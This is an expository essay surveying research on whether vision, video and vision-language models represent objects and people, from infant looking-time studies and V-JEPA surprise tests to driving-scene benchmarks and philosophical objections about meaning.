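The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that infants perceive objects according to a few principles. Cohesion means that an object holds together as it moves and stays separate from other things. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) quotes a practical test of cohesion, which is to grab part of something and pull. Whatever comes with your hand is the object. Continuity means that an object follows an unbroken path, so it cannot vanish in one place and turn up in another. Solidity means that objects cannot pass through each other. People obey these principles too. A woman's arm moves when she does, and she has to go round a van because she can't go through it.

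Infants cannot say what they expect, so researchers time how long they look. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then put a box in its path. The screen hid the box and either stopped where the box should have been, which was the possible event, or swung all the way over through the space the box occupied, which was the impossible event. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though it repeated the full swing that had already bored them. A simple preference for new movements would have made them look longer at the possible event.

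*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments in which infants of three and a half months represented hidden objects. Infants also expect animate agents to be solid, just as they do boxes and balls.

### Why a label does not require an object

Peters and Kriegeskorte distinguish seeing "stuff" from seeing "things". A visual system sees stuff when it summarises a region by its textures and materials. It sees a thing when it picks out one object and keeps a record of it, which it adds to as the object moves. Psychologists call this record an object file. When a woman walks behind a van, for example, a person watching her keeps her object file while she is out of sight.

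People rely heavily on an object's path to decide whether it is still the same object. If something goes behind a screen and comes out when and where its path would predict, people may still see a single object that has changed, even if it comes out in a different colour or as a different kind of thing. A classifier does not use paths, since it receives one image at a time and only has to produce a label.

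A detector that processes 30 frames a second draws 30 rectangles around the woman each second, and nothing in its output connects them. In a car, separate tracking software connects them using rules that engineers wrote. Under those rules, the car in Tempe could lose her history every time her label changed. A convolutional network that analyses each frame separately has no memory of the previous frame, so it cannot keep a record of the woman while she is out of sight. Peters and Kriegeskorte conclude that such networks lack any concept of an object, which goes slightly too far because it infers what a network lacks from what its task doesn't require.

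### Which patches belong together

A network that processes still images could satisfy part of the cohesion principle by representing which parts of an image belong to the same object. Comparing textures isn't enough for this. If two women in denim jackets stand side by side, a network that only compared textures would group one woman's sleeve with the other's instead of with her own shoe.

A probe can test for this in a vision transformer if it takes the activity for two patches, x and y, and computes

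score = xᵀAy + b,

where A is a table of learned weights and b a learned constant. Training adjusts them so that the score is high when both patches lie on the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Yihao Li, Saeed Salehi, Lyle Ungar and Konrad Kording reported that a probe of this general kind was right for more than 90 per cent of pairs. Removing the information from the networks' activity made them worse at their tasks, which suggests that they were using it.

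This is good evidence that an image network has more than a collection of unconnected textures, but it concerns only a single moment. A network could group the woman's sleeve and shoe correctly in every frame without representing her as the same woman from one frame to the next.

### Turning surprise into a number

To adapt the infant method, researchers need a system that predicts what will happen next. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, learns from ordinary videos with large blocks hidden. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers that describe it, and its predictor uses the visible blocks to predict the encoder's description of the hidden ones. The model doesn't have to predict individual pixels, so it can ignore details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree.

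Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA the start of a clip and measured how far its prediction was from what followed:

surprise = ‖p(f(earlier frames)) − g(whole clip)‖₁.

In this formula, f is the encoder, p is the predictor, and g is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. g describes the clip, and the researchers keep only the part of that description covering the later frames. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and the description of what happened is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the surprise is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5. The researchers repeated this along the clip and averaged the results. "Surprise" is only a name for this distance and doesn't imply that the system feels anything.

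Each test uses a pair of matching clips, one possible and one impossible. The model passes if its measured surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

A woman who walks behind a van may not come out, because she has stopped to answer her phone or got into the van. A rolling ball can't do either, which is one reason most tests use balls. A fairer test with a person would keep the van's doors in view and closed, then have it drive away to show the woman standing there in one clip and empty pavement in the other. The model passes if the empty pavement gives a higher surprise score than the woman, even if the scores are as close as 0.57 and 0.56.

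Measured differences in surprise between possible and impossible clips are small. On one set of clips about hidden or vanishing objects, V-JEPA's average surprise was 0.57 for the impossible clips and 0.56 for the possible ones. Surprise varied more than this from scene to scene, because some scenes are harder to predict. The comparison therefore works well only when the two clips match in everything except the impossible event.

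### How V-JEPA did

The largest V-JEPA model identified the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It did so for 66 per cent of pairs in GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62 per cent in InfLevel-lab, which shows filmed objects. Garrido and colleagues compared it with 20 untrained networks, a model that predicts pixels (VideoMAEv2), and two multimodal language models that they asked to name the impossible clip. The pixel model and the language models did only slightly better than the untrained networks.

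They also trained five smaller V-JEPA models and scored each physical property separately. The table shows the percentage of pairs these models passed for each property on which they did significantly better than untrained networks.

| Property | Collection | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects persist when hidden | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Objects persist when hidden | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
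| Objects persist when hidden | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Paths are continuous | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Paths are continuous | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Shape stays the same | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Unsupported objects fall off | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Motion does not change by itself | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

The untrained networks scored 58.4 per cent although they had learned nothing about falling, so some of the clips must have differed in other ways that indicated the answer.

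V-JEPA showed no significant gain on solidity in GRASP or InfLevel-lab, the two collections that tested it. It also showed none on collisions and constant colour in GRASP, or on gravity in InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab tests of solidity and gravity were partly unfair, because they depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA can only process three or four seconds at a time. This limit does not explain the GRASP results. These results suggest that V-JEPA had learned something like Spelke's principle of continuity but not her principle of solidity.

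The scores are also somewhat generous. For GRASP and InfLevel-lab, Garrido and colleagues tested the model with different numbers of frames and reported the best result for each property. This gives the model an advantage over infants, who aren't told which property is being tested. With the same number of frames for every property, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above those of untrained networks.

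Garrido and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea that core knowledge has to be innate. Even models trained on only 128 hours of different videos passed more than 70 per cent of IntPhys pairs for every property. In 2011, Carey said she knew of no mechanism that could learn representations of objects from perceptual primitives. V-JEPA is a candidate, but only if it passes these tests because it represents objects, and later tests give some reason to doubt this.

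### A harder set of clips

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 clips with realistic scenery, in which objects stay out of sight for longer and the camera sometimes turns away and back. As in IntPhys, each scene has four clips. In one example, two clips show a ball rolling down a path with a brick in the way. Bouncing off the brick is possible, and rolling straight through it is impossible. The other two clips have no brick, so rolling straight on is possible and swerving is impossible. A model that always assigned higher surprise to swerving balls would get one pair right and the other wrong.

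The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the older collection and on a part of the new one whose answers the researchers kept private.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, private part |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 56.1 |
| People | not given | 92.4 |

The private portion of the test has 172 pairs of clips, of which V-JEPA 2 passed 97. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 18 attempts. People judged each clip by itself, which is harder than comparing two, and their majority vote was still right for over 90 per cent of clips.

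Bordes and colleagues suspect memory is part of the problem, since objects stay hidden longer than in the older collections. Camera movement seems a less likely cause because V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did better with moving cameras than with fixed ones. The multimodal models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show how models from late 2026 would perform.

### What happens to a hidden ball

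Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, ran the experiment closest to the example of the woman behind the van. They made pairs of simple clips in which a ball moves along a row and its path leads into a hidden region. In one clip the ball continues through that region, and in the other, otherwise identical clip, it vanishes there. The researchers then compared V-JEPA 2's prediction for the hidden region with the encoder's representation of each version to see which it resembled more.

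At the moment the ball disappeared, the prediction was closer to "ball present" in 92 per cent of 60 scenes. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was zero. When the ball had stopped before going out of sight, the figure was higher, averaging 41 per cent from half a second onwards, but copying the last visible frame would have scored 97 or 98 per cent.

When a box closed over a ball, a probe could read the contents of the box from the activity of V-JEPA's encoder with at least 91 per cent accuracy for three and a half seconds. Yet half a second after the box closed, the same kind of probe found the ball in only 2 per cent of the predictor's outputs. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the training method explains the loss. Training hides a region for the whole clip and leaves its surroundings visible, so the predictor can fill the gap from what is next to it at the same moment and needs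 little information from earlier frames.

Other conditions gave less extreme results. One version of V-JEPA 2 kept the moving ball in its predictions for about a second when the researchers also hid most of the surroundings, as in its original training. A faint trace of the ball remained in the predictions even after they became closer to "ball absent".

The predictor improved with further training on natural videos in which regions were hidden only from some point onwards, and it kept the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds. But for much of the time the ball was hidden, its prediction was closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last seen. A car using this model might predict that the woman is still at the near end of the van when she is about to step out at the far end.

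Xie and Alanwar also trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on clips of balls in boxes. The share of scenes in which it kept the ball rose from 5 to 100 per cent, and its IntPhys score rose from 84.2 to 93.3. But training on clips without boxes also raised the IntPhys score. A model can therefore get better at IntPhys without getting better at tracking hidden objects, so V-JEPA's 98 per cent is weaker evidence of such tracking than it appears.

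### Surprise at the wrong thing

The main objection to all these tests is that a model may respond to some regularity in the clips that happens to accompany impossible events. A vanished ball doesn't move, for instance, and a still scene is easier to predict than a moving one. In the van test, a model could produce lower surprise for an empty pavement than for a woman walking out, even if it had kept track of her.

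*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested this with a falling sphere. The sphere fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, and it either stopped at that height or kept falling.

| What is below the sphere | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling | Higher surprise in V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible | stopping |
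| Opening | impossible | possible | stopping |

Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2's surprise was higher on average when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. Tests using only openings would therefore have suggested that the model understood support, while tests using only platforms would have suggested that it did not. When the researchers set a single surprise threshold for classifying clips as impossible, that threshold wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible clips.

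IntPhys and IntPhys 2 guard against this by using sets of four clips, in which the same movement is possible in one pair and impossible in the other. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that even controlled benchmarks do not fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to model change over time.

Another control is to check where in the picture the surprise arises. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches and moments at which the clips in each pair differed, and scored these separately from the whole clip. They tested 150 pairs on an early version of a small V-JEPA trained on video from head cameras worn by infants and young children. The whole-clip and local scores disagreed on 43 pairs. In 19 of these, the model passed on the whole clip but failed where the impossible event happened, so the pass must have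 come from somewhere else in the picture.

Xu and Cai compare this with research on infants, where an infant's gaze toward a particular region can reveal a reaction that total looking time hides. Similarly, the model passed 24 pairs when scored locally that it failed when scored on the whole clip. Local scoring can therefore reveal successes as well as failures that whole-clip scoring misses. Even so, the model passed fewer than half of the pairs by either method.

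V-JEPA 2 may still have learned something about objects. Hristov and colleagues trained a probe on its activity that could tell possible from impossible events in unfamiliar IntPhys 2 scenes 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for a model that reconstructs pixels. But the surprise score does not reliably measure what V-JEPA 2 has learned.

### Pedestrians who vanish

Video generators offer a different kind of evidence because they have to show what happens next. *PEDRA* (Appelle and Lynch, 2025) tested five of them on scenes with pedestrians. The researchers generated clips of about five seconds from either a written description or the first frame of a real street video, then used tracking software to follow everyone in the clips.

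Much of the behaviour was realistic. Crowds funnelled through exits, and people mostly kept to the pavement. But pedestrians also vanished partway along their paths (a failure of continuity), merged into one another (cohesion), and walked through people coming the other way (solidity). These failures were worst for small figures in the background.

In clips made from written descriptions, between 29 and 34 per cent of the tracks ended away from the edges of the frame, where nobody should be able to leave. This overstates how often people vanished, by an unknown amount, because a track also ends when somebody goes behind a lamp post or the software loses them, and Appelle and Lynch give no matching percentage for real footage. Collisions, in which people were within 10 centimetres of somebody else, occurred in 2.7 to 9.9 per cent of detections, depending on the generator, compared with 1.2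 per cent in real data.

If a person disappears from a generated street, the generator did not use a lasting representation of her to produce those frames, but the network may still have had one. Generators work on compressed video, which may lose small figures, and the makers of at least one generator had removed crowded street scenes from its training data. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes could tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 about as well from the internal activity of video generators as from that of models built to describe video. Accuracy was between roughly 55 and 68 per cent for every model. The generators' activity evidently contained about as much of this information as the other models' did, even if that was not much.

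Success on street videos would also need careful interpretation, because people stay visible in most of them and a generator can produce the next frame by slightly changing the last one. Zhang and colleagues designed a better test, in which two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again. Each object has to reappear in its own box, so a generator cannot succeed by putting everything back where it was. They trained a generator on tasks like this, and human judges ranked it first among the four models that continue a given video. The ranking only compares the generators and doesn't measure how often any of them got the answer right.

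### People and falling boxes

A perfect score on these tests would not show that a system has a concept of a human. Like the woman, a cardboard box that slides behind the van continues to exist, stays in one piece and cannot pass through the van's side. A system that tracked both equally well would have a grasp of objects, but it might represent the woman as just another object.

That would still be an advance on the detectors of 2019, which could not represent anything between frames. It would also be useful on the road. After the San Francisco collision, the taxi's software needed to represent that something it had just hit was still there, whether it was a box or a woman.

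While out of sight, the box will slow down and stop, but the woman may turn back, wait or start to run. Researchers could film each of them going behind the van and coming out again on the side where they went in. A system with a concept of a human should assign high surprise to the box returning by itself and much lower surprise to the woman returning. It should also assign high surprise if a shop-window dummy on a trolley returns by itself, because the dummy looks like a person but should move like the box. Passing with the dummy would be better evidence than passing with the box, because a system could tell the woman from the box by her outline alone.

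## Tests of what vision-language models know about people

Anyone can test whether a vision-language model distinguishes a woman from a box by asking it, without having to measure surprise. Given a photograph of a small figure at the kerb and a ball rolling into the road, a current model can answer that the figure is a child, that she may run after the ball and that a passing car could hurt her. Such answers are the strongest case against Shane's claim today. No line or texture in the photograph shows what the child will do next, so the model appears to draw on knowledge about children.

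However, that warning appears often in driving manuals, road-safety leaflets and accident reports. A model could produce it after recognising only the ball, or reading the word "ball" in the question. To find out whether the answer depends on the child in the picture, researchers have to vary the picture and the words separately.

### How a picture reaches the language model

Many of these systems join two networks. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, the first is CLIP's vision transformer. It cuts an image of 336×336 pixels into patches of 14×14 and produces a list of numbers for each of the 24×24 = 576 patches. A small connecting network converts each list into the format that the second network, a language model, uses for words. The language model receives the converted lists together with the question and computes

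P(next word | v₁, v₂, …, v₅₇₆, words so far),

where v₁ to v₅₇₆ are the converted lists. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Training on pictures paired with text makes the probabilities a vision-language model gives to possible answers depend on the picture. But its language model has already learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which. If the question alone makes one answer likely, the model can give that answer a high probability whatever the picture shows.

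*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses of these models in driving. Some systems state a driving decision and the reasons for it in words. Others produce the driving commands themselves, as SimLingo does in the simulator. The first experiments gave language models written descriptions of traffic in simplified simulators, and later systems take camera images directly. Developers hope that explanations in words will make self-driving systems easier to trust, since an ordinary network gives no reason for braking. That depends on the explanations being based on what the cameras recorded.

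### Driving questions without the picture

Xie and colleagues built a test called DriveBench to check this, and put its 20,498 questions about street scenes to 12 models. They showed the models clear images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as fog, darkness or a splash of water on the lens), and completely black images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about what a road user was doing, such as going ahead or turning left. Each question had three options, so random guessing would score about 33 per cent.

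| Who answered | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | not tested |
| Qwen2-VL, large version | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, small version | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, larger version | 50.0 | 50.0 |

GPT-4o did as well with a black image as with a clear one. It could guess because the questions included the camera's name and the object's position in the image, and an object in the middle of the front camera's view is usually a vehicle going ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every kind of degradation.

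The problem was even harder to see in longer answers. GPT-4o's driving advice, marked by another language model, averaged 75.8 out of 100 when GPT-4o was given clear images, 75.4 with degraded images and 73.2 with none. General advice to slow down and keep a safe distance suits almost any street, so it can score well without them. People who took part of the test did markedly worse when the images were degraded, as one would expect if they were relying on the images.

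If a model gives the same answer with and without a picture, that answer is no evidence that it used the picture. GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the images and 59.5% without them. These scores don't prove that it ignored the images, because it may have used them when it had them and guessed when it didn't, getting different questions right each time. Comparing its answers question by question could show which happened, but the total scores can't.

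A large fall is also hard to interpret. Phi-3 and the large Qwen2-VL dropped well below random guessing, perhaps because they sometimes declined to choose an option. Declining is the right response to a black image, but it earns no marks. Similarly, when Xie and colleagues mentioned the degradation in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images fell by 13 points, and models more often replied that they could not tell. Without the hint, they usually answered as if they could see.

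Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, to exclude those that needed earlier video frames. This may have made guessing easier by keeping some questions that GPT-4o could guess from the wording.

In one of its mistakes, GPT-4o answered that a pedestrian walking towards the left of the picture was turning left, although the question was about movement relative to the pedestrian's own heading. A person answers such questions by working out which way the pedestrian is facing, but GPT-4o seems to have used the direction of movement across the image.

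These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores say little about the models of late 2026. Researchers have since built harder tests. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that adds 20 kinds of disturbance to unstructured driving situations, and others on winter roads, fog and low light. It also describes ways to make answers depend more on the image. One of these, called VCD, runs the model on both the real image and a distorted copy, and scores each possible word by

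(1 + α) × (score with the real image) − α × (score with the distorted image),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 1 and "ahead" scores 3 with either image, while "left" scores 2.5 with the real image and 1 with the distorted one. The adjusted scores are 6 − 3 = 3 for "ahead" and 5 − 1 = 4 for "left". The method therefore favours the word that the picture supports over the word that was likely anyway.

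### Who is doing what to whom

Winoground, a more demanding test from 2022, consists of 400 sets, each with two different pictures and two captions. The captions in a set contain the same words in a different order, as in "a child chases a dog" and "a dog chases a child". Evans's generality constraint implies that anyone who can think the first thought should be able to think the second.

The model scores each of the four pairings of picture and caption, and passes a set only if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would meet this condition in 4 of their 24 possible orders, or 16.7 per cent of the time. People pass 85.5 per cent of sets. The first models tested, including CLIP, passed fewer than 10 per cent. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), models often identified the right objects but swapped their roles.

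*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 later reached 69.75 per cent. The paper also claims a score of 91.38 per cent, which would beat people, but under a looser rule that only requires the correct pairings to have a higher total than the incorrect ones. If the correct pairings score 0.30 and 0.25 and the incorrect ones 0.27 and 0.20, the model fails by the old rule because 0.27 is greater than 0.25, but passes by the new rule because 0.55 is greater than 0.47.

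Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that the old rule fails some models that have matched the pictures correctly overall. But the new rule raises the success rate of guessing from 16.7 to 50 per cent, and the human score was calculated under the old rule. A crude correction is to measure how far each score lies between guessing and a perfect score. For people this is (85.5 − 16.7)/(100 − 16.7), and for GPT-4.1 under the new rule it is (91.4 − 50)/(100 − 50). Both come to about 83 per cent. People might well have done better under the looser rule too, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 has overtaken them.

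The two pictures in each Winoground pair also usually come from unrelated scenes, so a model may be able to match them to their captions using differences that have nothing to do with roles. For *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) made 1,776 pairs of computer-generated pictures, with the two pictures in each pair differing in only one detail, such as the colour of a tin. They tested 22 networks of CLIP's general type, which compare one summary of the picture with one summary of the caption, and all 22 scored below the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. SigLIP, which solved most of the visual anagrams, scored 10.2 per cent in a smaller version and 13.5 per cent in a larger one. A network can evidently recognise an animal by the arrangement of its parts and still fail to keep track of which object has which property.

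The networks did very badly when two objects swapped a property. None passed more than 4.3 per cent of the pairs with swapped materials, and 21 of the 22 passed no more than 5.8 per cent of the pairs with swapped colours. Delisle and Perona conclude that the networks systematically preferred the wrong assignment. A simpler explanation is that the networks could hardly distinguish the two pictures. Whichever caption scored slightly higher with one picture would then score higher with the other, and the network would fail every such pair.

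Delisle and Perona also used 200 of the pairs to test three models that generate answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5 per cent of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12.0 per cent. Only 45 of the full 1,776 pairs swap the roles of two people or animals, so these scores mostly reflect how the models handle tins, patterns and positions.

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) directly tested whether models can tell who is doing what to whom. Each of its 192 generated pictures shows a man in red and a man in blue, one doing something to the other, such as pushing, feeding or bandaging him. The accompanying sentence is in one of six languages and may mention either man first. A model that treats the first man mentioned as the one who pushes will misread "blue is pushed by red".

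The models answered three questions about each case: who is acting in the picture, who is acting according to the sentence, and whether the two match. The larger Qwen3-VL answered almost everything correctly. A small version of InternVL3.5 was right 99.4 per cent of the time about the picture and 100 per cent of the time about Japanese sentences that mention the pushed man first, but only 54.5 per cent of the time about whether the two matched, because it accepted 90.3 per cent of the sentences that didn't match as well as 99.4 per cent of those that did.

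Part of that failure was a bias towards answering yes. When Abtahi and Maksud required a higher score before counting an answer as yes, accuracy rose to 87.8 per cent, although they needed labelled examples to choose the threshold. Instructing models to work out both roles before answering didn't reliably help. With that instruction, the accuracy of another small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 62.5 to 54.2 per cent on one group of Japanese sentences.

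Some models had trouble understanding the sentences. Qwen2.5-VL-32B identified the right man in almost every picture, but it was correct about only 36.4 per cent of German sentences that put the pushed man first. This is a failure to read German, so it isn't evidence about the model's understanding of pushing.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also generally scored highly, with some variation between languages. It is therefore no longer a good general objection to the better current models that they fail to represent who is pushing whom. However, the test has only 12 actions, and the two men always wear clearly different colours. A still picture also limits what anyone can tell. Several models did badly on chasing, where it may be unclear which man is the pursuer.

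### Predicting who will cross

Drivers constantly have to predict what people will do next, as with the child and the ball. For *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) collected night-time dashcam video from six cities and labelled 244 pedestrians by whether they went on to cross the road. They gave 115 two-second clips to Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.5 and five people. Each clip had one pedestrian marked and ended just before that pedestrian crossed or, if they did not cross, at a point where they were clearly visible. The pedestrian went on to cross in 32 of the clips.

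The table also lists the scores of two rules that ignore the video. Precision is the share of predicted crossings that happened, and recall is the share of actual crossings that were predicted. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Who or what predicted | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, on average | 88.2 | 75.5 | 85.6 | 80.2 |
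| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79.1 | 61.8 | 65.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 35.4 | 53.1 | 42.5 |
| Always "no" | 72.2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 27.8 | 27.8 | 100 | 43.5 |

Gemini's predictions were of very little use, since its accuracy was lower than that of always answering "no" and its F1 was slightly lower than that of always answering "yes". ChatGPT got 91 clips right, 8 more than always answering "no" would have, and it found about two thirds of the crossings with far fewer false alarms than Gemini. ChatGPT was clearly using information from the video, though not as well as people did.

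The individual errors are more informative than the totals. In New York, a lamp post briefly hid a dimly lit pedestrian. All five people correctly predicted that the pedestrian would cross, but Gemini predicted the opposite. It may have lost track of the pedestrian behind the post, though poor light could also explain the mistake. In Amsterdam, Gemini wrongly predicted that someone standing in a dark group would cross. ChatGPT made the same mistake in Hong Kong about a person who came into view late.

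People made mistakes too. In Buenos Aires, a pedestrian came out quickly from behind a large object and stopped at the last moment. All five people expected the pedestrian to cross, while both models correctly predicted that they would not. In Madrid, everyone was wrong about a person standing still at the kerb, who was waiting for a traffic light that then turned green. The clip did not show this, so knowledge about people could not have made the answer certain.

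One person labelled all the clips, and Takken and You acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. They had no matching daytime clips, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from darkness. The clips' endings may also have revealed some of the answers, because every clip of a crossing ends with somebody about to step into the road, while the other clips can end at any point. A model could then do fairly well by judging how close the pedestrian is to the road.

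Even good predictions would be ambiguous evidence of understanding. A person moving fast towards the kerb will probably cross, and a program could predict that from speed and direction without representing an intention. A harder case would be two women standing still at the same kerb, one watching for a gap in the traffic and the other waiting for a taxi.

### Which one is the odd one out

Another approach is to compare how people and models group things. Psychologists show someone three objects and ask which is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains why the choice depends on the third object. A tomato goes with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but if the third object is wine, the milk may go with that instead.

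To find a network's odd one out among three pictures, researchers record its activity for each picture as a list of numbers. For each pair of pictures, they multiply the two lists value by value and add up the results. The pair with the highest total belongs together, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. Suppose a network has one value for food and one for drink, with (2, 0) for a tomato, (1, 2) for milk and (1, 3) for wine. The total is 2 for tomato and milk, 2 for tomato and wine, and 1 + 6 = 7 for milk and wine, so the tomato is the odd one out.

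Asking somebody which two of three things go together can show whether they group by look or by meaning. Given an orange, an orange ball and a banana, somebody who groups by look pairs the orange with the ball, while somebody who groups by meaning pairs it with the banana. A test about people could use a woman standing, a woman in a wheelchair and a standing shop-window dummy.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compares 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 kinds of object with 20 million choices computed from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A statistical method reduced the human choices to 68 dimensions and the network's to 70. Two experts judged whether each dimension concerned meaning, such as being food, appearance, such as being round or green, or a mixture of the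 two. Meaning dominated the human dimensions, while appearance and mixed dimensions were much more important in the network. Four other networks showed a similar pattern.

These networks had learned only from images and labels. Du and colleagues (2025) compared human choices with those of two models that had also learned from language, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they found 66 dimensions behind each model's choices, and these agreed closely with the human dimensions. Some concerned meaning, such as being related to animals, and others concerned appearance, such as having a fine pattern. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists "body-related or people-related" among the 66 dimensions behind human choices.

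Mahner and colleagues found that networks group more by appearance than people do, whereas Du and colleagues found models that group much as people do. Both results can be right, because the models learned from very different material. Neither the size of the training set nor the presence of language alone fully explains the difference. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that models trained on images with text made almost no errors on the choices people made most consistently, but so did a large vision transformer trained on a huge image collection.

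ChatGPT-3.5 grouped objects in human-like ways although it could not take images, so such groupings are poor evidence that a model can see. Knowledge from text also seems least human-like where looks matter most. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from a text-only model, LLaMA3-70B, to predict people's choices among pictures. The model's representations predicted many of the choices, but fell short of the maximum of roughly 68 per cent set by disagreement between people, and differed from human judgement on visual properties.

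### Can text supply a concept of a person?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two castaways and learns which replies usually follow which messages. It can pass for one castaway in small talk, but when the other asks for help against an attacking bear, it has no useful answer, because it has never connected the word "bear" with a bear.

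A vision-language model is better placed to learn what "child" means than Bender and Koller's octopus, because its training connects the word with pictures of children. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn only from text, so the objection to a vision-language model has to be that this connection is too weak. The DriveBench results for GPT-4o support that objection, but the ROLECUE results for the larger Qwen3-VL count against it.

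There is some evidence that human vision may normally draw on language too. Chen and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures, and found that CLIP predicted activity in an object-recognition region better than networks trained without captions did. In 33 stroke patients, more damage to the pathway between that region and a language area was associated with a poorer match to CLIP and a better match to a network trained on images alone. This is a correlation in a small group. If human vision does normally draw on language, though, learning partly from captions does not by itself disqualify a model.

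From the 1970s onwards, the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus made the more radical objection that human understanding depends on having a body and needs, and on growing up among other people. A model can write that a car could hurt the child, but it has never been hurt or had to cross a road, and it does not care what happens to her.

The opposing view is that we can tell whether a system has a concept by how the system uses it. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that for many purposes the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill made a related argument about language models in 2022, that meaning comes largely from how a system's internal states relate to one another. On their account, a model without a body can have much of the concept of a child if its state for "child" is suitably related to its states for "run", "young" and "injury".

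If use is the test of whether a model has a concept, its failures count too. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared how a language model grouped things when asked in different ways. Its choices among three objects accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the distances estimated from people's choices on the same task, but its direct ratings of how similar two things are accounted for only 14 per cent. People's answers were much more consistent from task to task. The small version of InternVL3.5 had a comparable problem, since it identified who was pushing in the picture and in the sentence but could not determine whether the two matched. Wittgenstein is also hard to cite in support of the models, because he thought of language as part of a shared way of life, which includes looking out for children as well as talking about them.

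Those who agree with Piantadosi and Hill can reply that such failures come in degrees and have become rarer, as the larger models' results on roles suggest. That answers the charge of inconsistency well, but not Dreyfus's objection, which would stand even if a model made no mistakes. Until his defenders name something that a system without a body must get wrong about people, no test of a model's answers can count for or against them. Comparing people does not help much either. Someone who has never walked can understand perfectly well what a pedestrian is, but she too has a body, feels pain and has lived among other people.
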